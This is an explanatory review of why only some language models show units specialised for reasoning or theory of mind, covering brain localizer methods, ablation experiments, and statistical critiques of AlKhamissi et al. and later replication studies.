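# Why some language models develop specialised reasoning or social-cognition units and others do not

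## What it means for a language model to have specialised units

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers call it functional specialisation when some components of a network matter much more for one kind of task than for others. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this using the experiments that neuroscientists use to find specialised regions of the human brain. Every model they tested had units specialised for language, but of ten models, only three showed units specialised for reasoning and four showed units specialised for thinking about other minds. Why the models differ is an open question.

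### The parts of a model and the stages of its training

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" can reflect the noun it stands for. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. It expands the list into a longer list of hidden values, then shrinks it back to the original length. Each part adds its result to the token's list, which then goes to the next block.

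AlKhamissi and colleagues counted units, where a unit is one position in the list of numbers that a block outputs. LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), has 32 blocks that each output 4,096 numbers, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. Some later studies instead count neurons, which are the hidden values inside the feed-forward part of a block. Each block adds to the list it receives, so position 500 after block 10 still holds much of what it held after block 9, and units in successive blocks overlap in what they carry. A neuron, by contrast, is a separate computation with its own incoming and outgoing connections. A result about units may therefore not hold for neurons in the same model.

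Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error between the prediction and the actual token. The data mix is the proportion of each kind of text, such as code, mathematics or fiction, in the pretraining material. The resulting model is called a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it further on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

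The training stage matters when someone claims that a model has some ability. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, note that many models learn grammar from pretraining alone, whereas reasoning and social skills often improve with later stages. A claim that "language models succeed at theory of mind" therefore often applies only to tuned models. The models they discuss are several generations old and their list of failures is out of date, but the caution about stages still applies.

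### Four networks in the human brain

All this work is modelled on a division of labour that neuroscientists have mapped in the human brain. Four networks are relevant, and the evidence that they are distinct is stronger for some pairs than for others.

The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. It responds when someone listens to, reads or produces sentences. In the brain-imaging work that Mahowald and colleagues review, it does not respond to arithmetic, logic problems, computer code, music or reasoning about what somebody else is thinking. Brain damage provides similar evidence. Some people with global aphasia, often caused by a stroke, can play chess, do sums and handle complicated social situations even though they have lost almost all ability to speak or understand speech.

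*Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization of multiple specialized large-scale distributed networks* mapped the language network without a language task, by finding regions whose activity rises and falls together within an individual's brain. It then tested what the network responds to. Meaningful sentences activated it, while neighbouring networks barely reacted or became less active. This method addresses the possible objection that neuroscientists find a separate language network because they search for it with a language task.

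*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises a different objection, that a split between language and thought in adults with brain damage does not prove that the two developed separately. That seems right. The brain evidence can show what a finished division looks like, but it is much weaker on how one forms, which is the question when comparing differently trained models.

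The multiple demand (MD) network covers frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain. It responds more as almost any task gets harder, including arithmetic, logic, reading code and remembering locations. This holds even when the problem is given in words, as it is to a language model. *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) linked the MD network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers estimated how much of the brain damage in each of 80 patients fell within each network. Damage to the MD network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language network did not. Damage to the language network predicted a loss of verbal fluency, while damage to the MD network did not.

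*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, a larger study, tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a difficult test of completing visual patterns. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group. Since the MD network also includes parietal regions, the causal evidence based on these results is good for the network's frontal part but weaker for the rest.

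The theory of mind (ToM) network sits mainly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides, and along the midline of the brain. It responds when people work out what someone believes, wants or intends. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* (Paunov, Blank and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this network is separate from the language network outside tightly controlled laboratory tasks. The researchers scanned 43 adults who heard stories and dialogues, watched silent films and animations about characters with intentions, or listened to an expository text with no mental states in it. They measured how closely each person's brain activity over time matched everyone else's. In the ToM network, activity matched across people during material about minds, with or without words, but only weakly during the expository text. In the language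 network, it matched during anything in words, including the expository text. These results are consistent with evidence that some people with severe aphasia can still reason about other minds if the test is non-verbal, and that some autistic people who struggle with such reasoning have intact grammar and vocabulary. The two networks do interact, though, and earlier scans of people following stories found that activity in the two was partly correlated.

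Intuitive physics is the least settled of the four. According to *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited for physical inference*, parts of the frontal and parietal cortex respond more when people predict how objects will move than during other tasks of equal difficulty, and damage there can impair mechanical reasoning. The evidence that physical reasoning is separate from social reasoning looks strong. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports a broad division between regions that respond more to objects and those that respond more to agents, although some surprising events, such as an agent passing through a solid object, engage both.

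The physics regions are hard to separate from the MD network because the two overlap substantially. In *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, Maione and Liu (2026) scanned 28 adults as they tracked dots that either bounced like billiard balls or chased each other like animals, and as they remembered four or eight squares on a grid. Regions that preferred the bouncing dots responded just as strongly to the extra memory load, but regions sensitive to memory load showed no strong preference for the bouncing dots. The physics regions therefore do something besides physics, so an overlap between a language model's physics and mathematics units would not clearly distinguish it from a brain.

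*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses all four networks as its template, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues left out the physics network. Han and colleagues admit that nobody has tested many of their tasks on people in a brain scanner, so matching those tasks to networks is an informed guess.

A language model need not specialise as a brain does. Brain activity uses energy, and giving each kind of task its own small set of cells is one way to save it, but standard transformer training doesn't penalise a model for having many active neurons. If models specialise anyway, there must be another reason. Han and colleagues suggest that it is the need to keep different computations from interfering with each other.

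### Localizers and ablations

A localizer is a pair of matched stimulus sets. One set engages the mental function of interest, and the other is similar in every other respect. Subtracting the response to the second set from the response to the first ideally isolates that function. For language, people in a scanner read sentences and then lists of pronounceable non-words. Both involve looking at letters and paying attention, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. For theory of mind, the usual contrast is between stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs or maps, which also misrepresent the world but without requiring anyone to hold a false belief. For the MD network, the contrast is between hard and easy versions of a task.

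The transfer to a language model is almost literal. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words and recorded every unit's activity. They then computed Welch's t statistic for each unit:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(variance for sentences / 240 + variance for non-words / 240)

A large positive t means the unit responds more to sentences, by a margin that is large relative to its ordinary variation. The top 1% of units by this measure of selectivity, about 1,310 in LLaMA-3-8B, became the model's candidate language network.

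A localizer can mislead in two ways. First, the control may not match. If the belief stories mention more people than the photograph stories, a unit that merely responds to names will rank high as a "theory of mind" unit. Second, a ranking always has a top 1%, so the procedure would return 1,310 units even in a model with no specialisation. The same problem arises with brains, where Maione and Liu took the most active 10% of each search area and note that this yields a region in every participant. Finding units with a localizer is therefore not evidence of specialisation until someone tests what those units do.

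That test is ablation, in which the experimenter disables the chosen units, by setting their activity to zero or another value, and measures what the model can no longer do. Removing enough units harms any network, so the experimenter also disables an equal number of units picked at random from the remainder and compares the damage. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this with three random draws per model. In their simplest example, the model Mistral-7B normally continues the prompt "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so after losing a random 1% of its units, but after losing its top 1% of language units it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

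*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares the units a localizer selects with random units and also with the units that are least active during the task. The second comparison is a useful check on whether the localizer's ranking carries any information about the units' importance.

Even if disabling the chosen units does more harm than disabling random ones, they might matter for every task. They are specialised only if disabling them hurts one kind of task much more than others. This is hard to test for language units because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without them can't understand the question, so it fails at any task posed in words, including arithmetic. A person with aphasia can still be given tasks without words, such as chess problems. Modularity is the stronger claim that different kinds of task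 rely on largely different sets of units or neurons across the model. Testing it requires disabling each set in turn and measuring the effect on every kind of task.

### Readable, selective and necessary

Papers on this subject make three kinds of claim that sound alike. The weakest is that information can be read from a model's internal activity. Researchers test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from that activity, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains the information, but the model may not use it. The second claim is selectivity, which means that a unit is more active for one kind of input than another, such as belief stories rather than photograph stories. The third is causal necessity, which means that performance falls when the unit is removed.

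An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a tiny model has two units and one job, which is to say whether Anna will look for her ball in the basket or in the box. It answers "basket" when this score is positive and "box" when it is negative:

score = 2 × A + 0 × B

Unit A has an activity of +1 if Anna last saw the ball in the basket, and −1 if she last saw it in the box. In photograph stories, it encodes the location shown in the photograph in the same way. Unit B responds to words such as "thinks" and "believes". Its activity is 5 in belief stories and 0.2 in photograph stories.

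A localizer ranks unit B first, and a probe can read from B almost perfectly whether a story is about a belief. But B has a weight of zero in the score, so disabling it changes no answers. B is selective but unnecessary. Unit A is not selective, since its average activity is the same in both sets of stories, yet disabling it makes the score zero every time, and the model can then only guess. An experimenter who ablated only the top-ranked unit would wrongly conclude that the model has no components dedicated to the task.

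Ablation can also miss units that matter. If a third unit copies A and also feeds the score, disabling either A or the copy has no effect, because the other still determines the sign of the score. A drop in performance is good evidence that the disabled units mattered, but the lack of a drop is weaker evidence that the model has no specialised units. For all the models without apparent reasoning or social units, the evidence is of this weaker kind.

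### Candidate explanations

Five explanations for the difference between models are in play, and more than one could be true.

- Data mix: a model that saw more mathematics, code or fiction in pretraining might set aside units for that kind of material.
- Training method: the pretraining objective, the instruction tuning or the reinforcement learning could create specialised units or break them up.
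- Architecture: the way the blocks are built could make separation easier or harder, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises the possibility that separating language from other abilities will take new architectures or new training procedures.
- Size or competence: a model that is too small or too weak to do a task may have no machinery for it that could specialise, and AlKhamissi and colleagues tested nothing above 13 billion parameters.
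- Faulty measurement: the models might hardly differ, with the localizer missing the relevant units in some of them or chance producing the appearance of specialisation in others.

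## The experiment that found reasoning and social units in only some models

The finding that only some models have reasoning or social units comes from a single paper. AlKhamissi and colleagues released it as a preprint in November 2024 and published it in 2025 at NAACL, a large conference on language processing. They located language units in 18 models and disabled those units in ten of them. For reasoning and theory of mind, they also used ten models. These were all instruction-tuned, because the tests included no worked examples and the models had to follow instructions.

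All ten models in one group had language units, and three of the ten in the other had reasoning units. Only Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct were in both groups, so this comparison is partly between different models. That probably matters little, because the language group included base versions of several of the tuned models, and language units sat in much the same layers before and after instruction tuning.

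### The language result as a yardstick

For the language localizer, the researchers used each unit's activity at the last token of each text. They set the top 1% of units to zero and tested the models on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP mostly test grammar, and GLUE covers broader tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The average score across the ten models and three benchmarks was 73% for intact models, 71% with a random 1% of units disabled, and 45% with the language units disabled.

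The language results are clearer than any of the reasoning or social results. In every model, disabling language units lowered scores more than disabling random units. The smallest gap was in GPT2-XL, which scored 58% with its language units disabled and 69% with random units disabled. Much smaller ablations also lowered scores. Disabling 163 units in LLaMA-2-7B, or 0.125% of the total, cut its average from 72% to 52%. The language units also responded more strongly to new sentences than to scrambled words, nonsense sentences, arithmetic or C++ code.

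### Localizers for reasoning and for other minds

The arithmetic version of the multiple demand (MD) localizer used in brain scanning compares hard sums like 18 + 5 with easy ones like 4 + 2. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the problems somewhat harder for language models. Their 100 hard problems added or subtracted two numbers between 100 and 200, and their 100 easy ones used numbers between 1 and 20. The two sets also differ in how many digits the numbers have, so a unit that simply responds to three-digit numbers would also rank high.

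For theory of mind (ToM), the researchers took ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories directly from brain research. In one belief story, a family leaves a tied game because they expect rain to postpone it, but the game finishes 5–3 while they are on the subway. The model then reads the statement that the family arrives home believing the score is 5–3, followed by the answer "False". One photograph story is about books from the early 1900s that describe a country's prosperity shortly before a plague ruins its economy.

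For both localizers, the researchers averaged each unit's activity over all the tokens of the text instead of using only the last one. The ToM texts began with the instructions for people in the scanner, including which button to press. These instructions were the same in both sets of texts, so including them in the average could only dilute any difference between the stories.

Ten stories per set is also very few for ranking more than 100,000 units. Even if no unit in LLaMA-3.1-8B distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1,300 units, as many as the top 1% contains, would exceed a t value of 2.55 by chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that the ToM units were more scattered across layers than the language or MD units, and suggest that the small number of stories may be why. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) also describe the data set behind this ToM result as very small in *On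 Emergent Social World Models*.

### The tests and the expected patterns

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the MD units on a multiple-choice version of MATH, a benchmark of 4,914 mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The human MD network responds more as tasks get harder, so the researchers expected disabling a model's MD units to reduce accuracy more on harder questions.

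The researchers tested the ToM units with ToMi, a set of 620 short computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object from one place to another. The model has to choose between two places, so guessing scores 50%. In the 231 false-belief questions, a character was away when the object moved and should look in the old place. In the 389 true-belief questions, the character saw the move and should look in the new one. A model that could no longer track beliefs but still knew where the object was would fail the false-belief questions and pass the true-belief ones.

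In both tests, the researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They did not report how models perform on ToMi without the MD units, or on MATH without the ToM units. Their evidence for specialisation therefore comes from comparing questions within each test, such as hard with easy ones, and from comparing these units with random ones.

### Which models showed an effect

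AlKhamissi and colleagues found the MD pattern in Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. They count four models with ToM units but name only LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The fourth is almost certainly LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only other model in which disabling the ToM units cut the false-belief score by more than five points and did more harm than disabling random units.

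The scores below are percentages of correct answers, taken from the paper's appendix. "Random" is the average of three random sets, and the MATH scores are averages over the five levels.

| Model | MATH, intact | MATH, no MD units | MATH, random | False belief, intact | False belief, no ToM units | False belief, random | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | MD and ToM |
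| Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | MD and ToM |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | MD |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | ToM |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | ToM (inferred) |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 28.0 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 | neither |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | neither |
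| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 24.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | neither |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 | neither |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | neither |

Phi has by far the largest MD effect, losing eight points on MATH when its MD units were removed and none when random units were removed. LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma each lost about four points without their MD units, against about one without random units. The ToM effects are larger. The four models lost 14 to 16 points on false-belief questions without their ToM units and 4 to 10 without random units, while their true-belief scores changed by less than four points.

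In these results, Phi has reasoning units but no social units, and Mistral has the reverse, so the models can't be ranked from less to more specialised. If size or general ability were the whole explanation, both kinds of unit should tend to appear together. A difference in the mix of training data could more easily produce this pattern, since one model might have been trained on a lot of mathematics and little fiction, and another on the opposite. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues did not compare the models' training data.

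The LLaMA-2 results suggest that size matters, since the 13B version shows both effects and the 7B version shows neither. But Phi is one of the smallest models in the group and has the largest MD effect. The ten models also differ in data, training and architecture, so comparing them can't establish which of these factors explains the results.

### Whether the reasoning effect grows with difficulty

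The MATH scores by level do not fit the expected pattern well. Each number below is the score without MD units minus the score without random units, so a negative number means the MD units mattered more. Level 5 is the hardest.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | −11.6 | −11.2 | −7.6 | −8.9 | −8.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | +1.6 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.6 | −4.9 |
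| Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct | −1.6 | −1.5 | −4.7 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −2.7 |

In Phi, the extra damage is largest on the two easiest levels. In LLaMA-2-13B, the easiest questions show no extra damage, but the damage doesn't grow steadily after that. In Gemma, it is largest at middle difficulty. Mistral is the only one of the ten models in which the damage increases at every step, yet AlKhamissi and colleagues do not count it among the models with MD units. Mistral's differences are small and may be noise, but some of the differences that led them to count LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma may be noise too.

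Several models score so close to 25% on hard questions that their scores can't fall much further. This might hide a real increase in the effect with difficulty in Phi, whose intact score falls from 52% at level 1 to 32% at level 5. The scores do support the claim that Phi's MD units matter for mathematics questions at every level. That is weaker than the claim that Phi has an analogue of the human MD network, and we would also expect it if the localizer had found units that process numbers.

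### Whether the social effect concerns beliefs

A model can do badly on false-belief questions without losing anything specific to beliefs. If damage makes it name the object's latest location more often, its false-belief score falls while its true-belief score holds steady or rises. With its ToM units ablated, Phi appears to have chosen the new location nearly every time, scoring 18% on false-belief questions and 98% on true-belief questions. Ablating random units produced almost the same scores, 18% and 97%.

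Phi's result is poor evidence that it lacks social units. Disabling random units removed most of its ability to answer false-belief questions, so disabling its ToM units could hardly lower its score further. Similarly, disabling random units lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on these questions by 35 points, while disabling its ToM units lowered it by only five. Some of the random sets may have included a few units that matter for almost everything. A comparison with such a damaging control can't show whether a model has specialised units.

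The appendix also reports ToMi scores for ablations of 2% of units. Phi showed no ToM effect when 1% of units were disabled, but at 2% its false-belief score fell to 7% without its ToM units, compared with 28% without random units. Its true-belief score was still 98% without the ToM units, so the larger gap may again reflect a tendency to answer with the latest location. Still, Phi is the clearest example of a model with reasoning units but no social units, and whether it fits that description depends on how many units the experimenter disables.

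The larger ablation strengthens the case for Mistral, which AlKhamissi and colleagues give as their example of a model with ToM units. At 1%, the scores after ablating ToM units and after ablating random units differ by only 5.5 points on 231 questions, and the standard error of a single score is about three points. At 2%, the gap is 26 points. LLaMA-2-13B, Gemma and LLaMA-3.1-8B have gaps of about 10 to 12 points at both sizes. These four models are the paper's best evidence for specialisation beyond language.

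### Grouping the models before testing them

AlKhamissi and colleagues report significance for groups of models, but they used the outcome to form the groups. They put the three models with an apparent MD effect in one group and the other seven in another, and found a significant difference between MD and random ablation only in the first. They did the same for ToM, with groups of four and six.

If none of the ten models had reasoning units, the gaps between MD and random ablation would be only noise around zero. The three models with the most negative gaps would still average about one standard deviation below zero, and the other seven about half a standard deviation above it. A test on those three would tend to find an effect because they were selected for their negative gaps.

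The p-value for the MD group is weak even without this problem. The published PDF gives it as p < 5⁻² (the exponent is garbled in the web version). Taken literally, 5⁻² is 0.04. If the researchers meant 5 × 10⁻², it is 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. The ToM group has p < 5⁻⁵, which is 0.0003 or 0.00005 on the same two readings, and the language result has p < 5⁻²³⁸. The paper does not state which test produced the MD and ToM values.

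The appendix has the scores needed to test all ten models together, which avoids selecting models by their results. On MATH, MD ablation lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points more than random ablation did, and a paired t-test on the ten differences gives p ≈ 0.19. On false-belief questions, ToM ablation lowered scores by an average of 2.9 points more than random ablation did, with p ≈ 0.5. Excluding Qwen2.5-3B raises the false-belief gap to 6.6 points and lowers p to about 0.005, but dropping a model after seeing its scores is also a form of selection.

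An average over ten models can't rule out a real effect in one or two of them, and Phi's MD effect is large enough to take seriously. Establishing an effect in a single model would require many more than three random sets, because a chosen set no different from a random one would still do more damage than all three one time in four.

### What the researchers leave open

AlKhamissi and colleagues are fairly cautious about these results. They say that reasoning and social systems may emerge more sparsely than language systems, or may be more complex or harder to identify. Only the first would be a real difference between models. They also ask whether training data or the training objective affects whether specialised units emerge, but their question is about language units, and they did not test it. They called the reasoning results "mixed", and Han and colleagues later used the same word.

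The researchers list several limitations. Specialisation might appear only in models larger than the ones they tested. They used one benchmark for each function, and they selected the top 1% of units for MD, which may be more or fewer than a model devotes to hard problems. They also used stimuli from neuroscience that were meant to locate regions in human brains, and they suggest that language models may need their own localizers. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* repeated the MD and ToM experiments on a larger scale, with two of the four original researchers taking part, and did not confirm the original effects.

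## Repeating the localizer experiments with more models and stimuli

Two later papers repeated parts of this experiment and reached different conclusions. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (August 2025), Yassine Jamaa and three colleagues, including AlKhamissi, applied the original localizers to mostly new and larger models. They found that disabling reasoning or social units did no more harm than disabling random ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the ten theory of mind (ToM) stories with a much larger set. They found units that matter for reasoning about minds, but these units also seem to matter for other tasks.

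### The original localizers in larger models

Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters, and all were instruction-tuned. The ToM and multiple demand (MD) localizers were the same as before, and the researchers again set the top 1% of units to zero. Much of the rest was different:

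- Only four of the 11 language models had been in the ToM and MD experiments of AlKhamissi and colleagues: Phi-3.5-Mini, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.
- Each model had to generate the letter of its chosen answer. In the first experiment, the researchers had compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers themselves.
- The researchers drew 15 random sets of units per model instead of three. A chosen set that is no different from a random one would do more damage than all 15 only one time in 16, instead of one time in four.
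- They also disabled the 1% of units with the lowest t values, which they call the bottom units.
- They used three benchmarks for each function instead of one.

The ToM benchmarks were the 231 false-belief questions from ToMi, 686 from OpenToM, and 642 from FanToM. Characters in OpenToM have personalities and intentions, and FanToM is about conversations that people leave and rejoin, so they miss some of what was said. For mathematics, the language models answered questions from MATH, and the vision-language models answered questions about images from MathVista and MMStar.

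Disabling the top units did not lower scores significantly more than the control ablations did on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, disabling the bottom units lowered scores significantly more than disabling the top units or random ones. On all three ToM benchmarks, disabling the MD units lowered scores more than disabling the ToM units.

The MATH result is less damaging to the localizer than it seems. A unit's t value is negative when it responds more to the control set, so the units with the lowest t values are those whose responses most favor easy sums with small numbers, not the least active units, as the paper describes them. These units may well carry information about numbers, since a model can encode a quantity just as easily in activity that falls as the quantity grows as in activity that rises. It is therefore not very surprising that removing them does damage, and this suggests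 that a localizer that keeps only positive t values misses some of the units it is meant to find.

It is harder to explain away the comparison with random units, which doesn't depend on what the bottom units do.

### Whether the earlier differences between models reappeared

Jamaa and colleagues show each model as an unlabelled dot and don't give scores by model name, so readers can't tell whether Phi-3.5-Mini again lost more on MATH without its MD units, or whether LLaMA-3.1-8B again lost more on false-belief questions without its ToM units. The second experiment left out the other models with apparent effects in the first (LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct), so it covered only one of the three models with MD units and one of the four with ToM units.

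The significance tests compared averages over models, which is a poor way to check a claim that only some models have specialised units. In the first experiment, the extra damage from disabling MD units varied between models with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. If it varied as much among the 11 new models, the average would have to reach roughly 2.1 points to be significant. Suppose that three of the 11 had real MD units with an effect of five points, the average for the three models in the first experiment, and that the other eight had none. The overall average would be only about 1.4 points, and the test would probably miss the effect.

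The first ten models together show about the same result, an average of 1.4 points, which is not significant. The two experiments therefore hardly conflict on MATH. The first looked more positive mainly because the researchers grouped the models by outcome.

The new scoring method could hide effects too. To answer with a letter, a model has to read the labelled options, match its answer to one of them and follow the required format. Damage to any of these steps lowers the score, whichever units the experimenter disabled, so a specific loss is harder to see. But Jamaa and colleagues chose the method because it tests whether the model can understand the question and select an answer, which comparing probabilities does not fully test. They also left out ToMi's true-belief questions. Without those, a model that has lost track of beliefs looks the same as one that has become worse at everything.

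### How many units ten stories select by chance

The small number of ToM stories is a more basic problem that affects both experiments. If LLaMA-3.1-8B had no selective units, about 1,311 units (0.01 × 131,072) would still pass a one-sided test at the 1% level by chance, which is as many as the top-1% rule selects. An experimenter could therefore report that every selected unit passed the test.

The chance units would even look strongly selective. If a unit's activity has standard deviation s in both sets of stories, then with n stories per set

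t = difference between the two averages / (s × √(2/n))

With ten stories per set, the cut-off is t = 2.55. To reach it, a unit needs a difference of 1.14 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a large effect. With ten new stories per set, the average difference across these units would fall to about zero.

Adding stories doesn't reduce the share of units that pass by chance, which stays at 1%, but it makes units with a real difference in response easier to find. Suppose 1,311 units really respond more to belief stories, by half a standard deviation. With ten stories per set, about 10% of them would pass, so about 130 real units would be mixed with about 1,300 that passed by chance. With 100 stories per set, about 88% of the real units would pass, and most would rank well above those that passed by chance.

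The calculation assumes that stories are independent and that activity is normally distributed. Units are not independent of each other, but the calculation doesn't require them to be. Each block adds to the list of numbers it receives, so a unit that passes by chance in block 10 will often pass in block 11 too. Units selected by chance can therefore cluster in neighbouring layers and look like an organised network.

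The only way to tell whether the units were selected by chance is to test them on new items. This test rules out only chance, because a unit that responds just to people's names could also pass it on new stories.

This may explain part of what Jamaa and colleagues found. A ToM set chosen using ten stories could be close to a random set, while an MD set chosen using 100 sums should at least contain units that reliably respond to something. Disabling the MD units would then do more damage than disabling the ToM units, even on ToM questions. Some damage on ToM questions is also to be expected because the human MD network responds to difficult tasks of almost any kind. But this doesn't explain why disabling MD units harmed performance on mathematics no more than disabling random units did.

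### A larger localizer for theory of mind

Tsvilodub and colleagues built four new localizers from material that researchers had used to identify the ToM network in brain scans. They gave GPT-5 examples and had it write 1,400 new items, 100 for each of 14 kinds of story. The items cover the seven abilities in a standard classification of ToM tests: understanding other people's beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge and perceptions, and understanding non-literal communication.

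- LatentBeliefs contrasts stories about false beliefs and unfulfilled desires with four controls: outdated photographs or documents, physical causes, descriptions of objects and descriptions of people. The last of these helps to exclude units that merely respond to the mention of a person.
- CommunicativeIntent contrasts ironic or deceptive remarks with literal or irrelevant ones.
- MoralIntent contrasts people who knowingly put someone else in danger with people who accidentally harm themselves.
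- GameBeliefs uses the same story for both conditions and changes only the question. In one item, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro and he rejects it. The ToM question is about what Ben believes of Nora, and the control question is about how much money he will have.

The researchers also pooled all four into a single localizer. They added stricter versions for LatentBeliefs, CommunicativeIntent and the two combined, which score each unit by its lowest t value across all pairings of a ToM condition with a control condition. A unit ranks high only if it responds more to each kind of ToM story than to each kind of control. This made eight localizers in total.

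The researchers also selected units more strictly. A unit had to show a significant difference after correction for the number of units tested, and they kept at most the top 1%. The stricter combined localizer often selected fewer, so the procedure no longer automatically assigned each model a fixed number of ToM units. The researchers ranked units by the absolute value of t, which avoids the problem with the bottom units. They also recorded activity at the last token before the answer, where the model should have computed the information needed to answer, instead of averaging over the whole text.

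To check whether units were being selected by chance, Tsvilodub and colleagues selected them using 90% of the items and tested them on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times with a different tenth each time. The selected units responded differently to the two conditions in at least eight of the ten tests for the ordinary localizers, and in five to seven for the stricter ones, except the stricter combined localizer, which a coding error left out. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one test in 20. The models therefore contain units that reliably distinguish these kinds of item, which nobody had shown for the ten-story localizer.

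### Ablating the new units

The researchers disabled units in 20 models and ran each model on 19 to 24 tests of ToM or pragmatics, using only tests on which the intact model had scored above chance. Pragmatics is the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony, hints and metaphors. For comparison, the researchers disabled an equal number of units with the smallest difference between the two conditions, rather than random units.

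The table gives coefficients from their regression, averaged over models. In the two middle columns, a positive number means disabling the ToM units did more damage than disabling the control units. The last column compares the damaged model with the intact one on tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another. Brackets give 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the value, according to the regression.

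| Localizer | Extra damage, ToM | Extra damage, pragmatics | Damage, language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.49 [0.36, 0.61] | 0.50 [0.39, 0.63] | 0.36 [0.06, 0.64] |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.27 [0.14, 0.40] | 0.22 [0.09, 0.34] | 0.20 [−0.10, 0.50] |
| LatentBeliefs, strict | 0.14 [0.00, 0.27] | 0.15 [0.02, 0.28] | 0.18 [−0.12, 0.47] |
| All four pooled | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] | 0.05 [−0.07, 0.17] | 0.10 [−0.19, 0.40] |
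| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, strict | −0.04 [−0.17, 0.09] | −0.10 [−0.22, 0.03] | 0.04 [−0.26, 0.33] |
| CommunicativeIntent | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] | −0.05 [−0.18, 0.07] | 0.03 [−0.26, 0.32] |
| MoralIntent | −0.11 [−0.24, 0.02] | −0.08 [−0.20, 0.05] | 0.08 [−0.22, 0.38] |
| CommunicativeIntent, strict | −0.12 [−0.24, 0.02] | −0.13 [−0.26, −0.01] | 0.03 [−0.27, 0.33] |

Across all eight localizers, disabling the selected units damaged ToM by 0.06 more than disabling the control units did, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.11. If the coefficients are log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of regression, that is a little over one percentage point for a model that scores 70%. Disabling the selected units caused 0.25 of damage in total, and disabling the control units caused about three quarters as much.

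The localizers vary widely around this average. On the same scale, GameBeliefs gives an extra loss of about 11 points and LatentBeliefs one of about six. The five localizers outside those two families show no extra damage to ToM. Without GameBeliefs, the remaining seven coefficients average close to zero.

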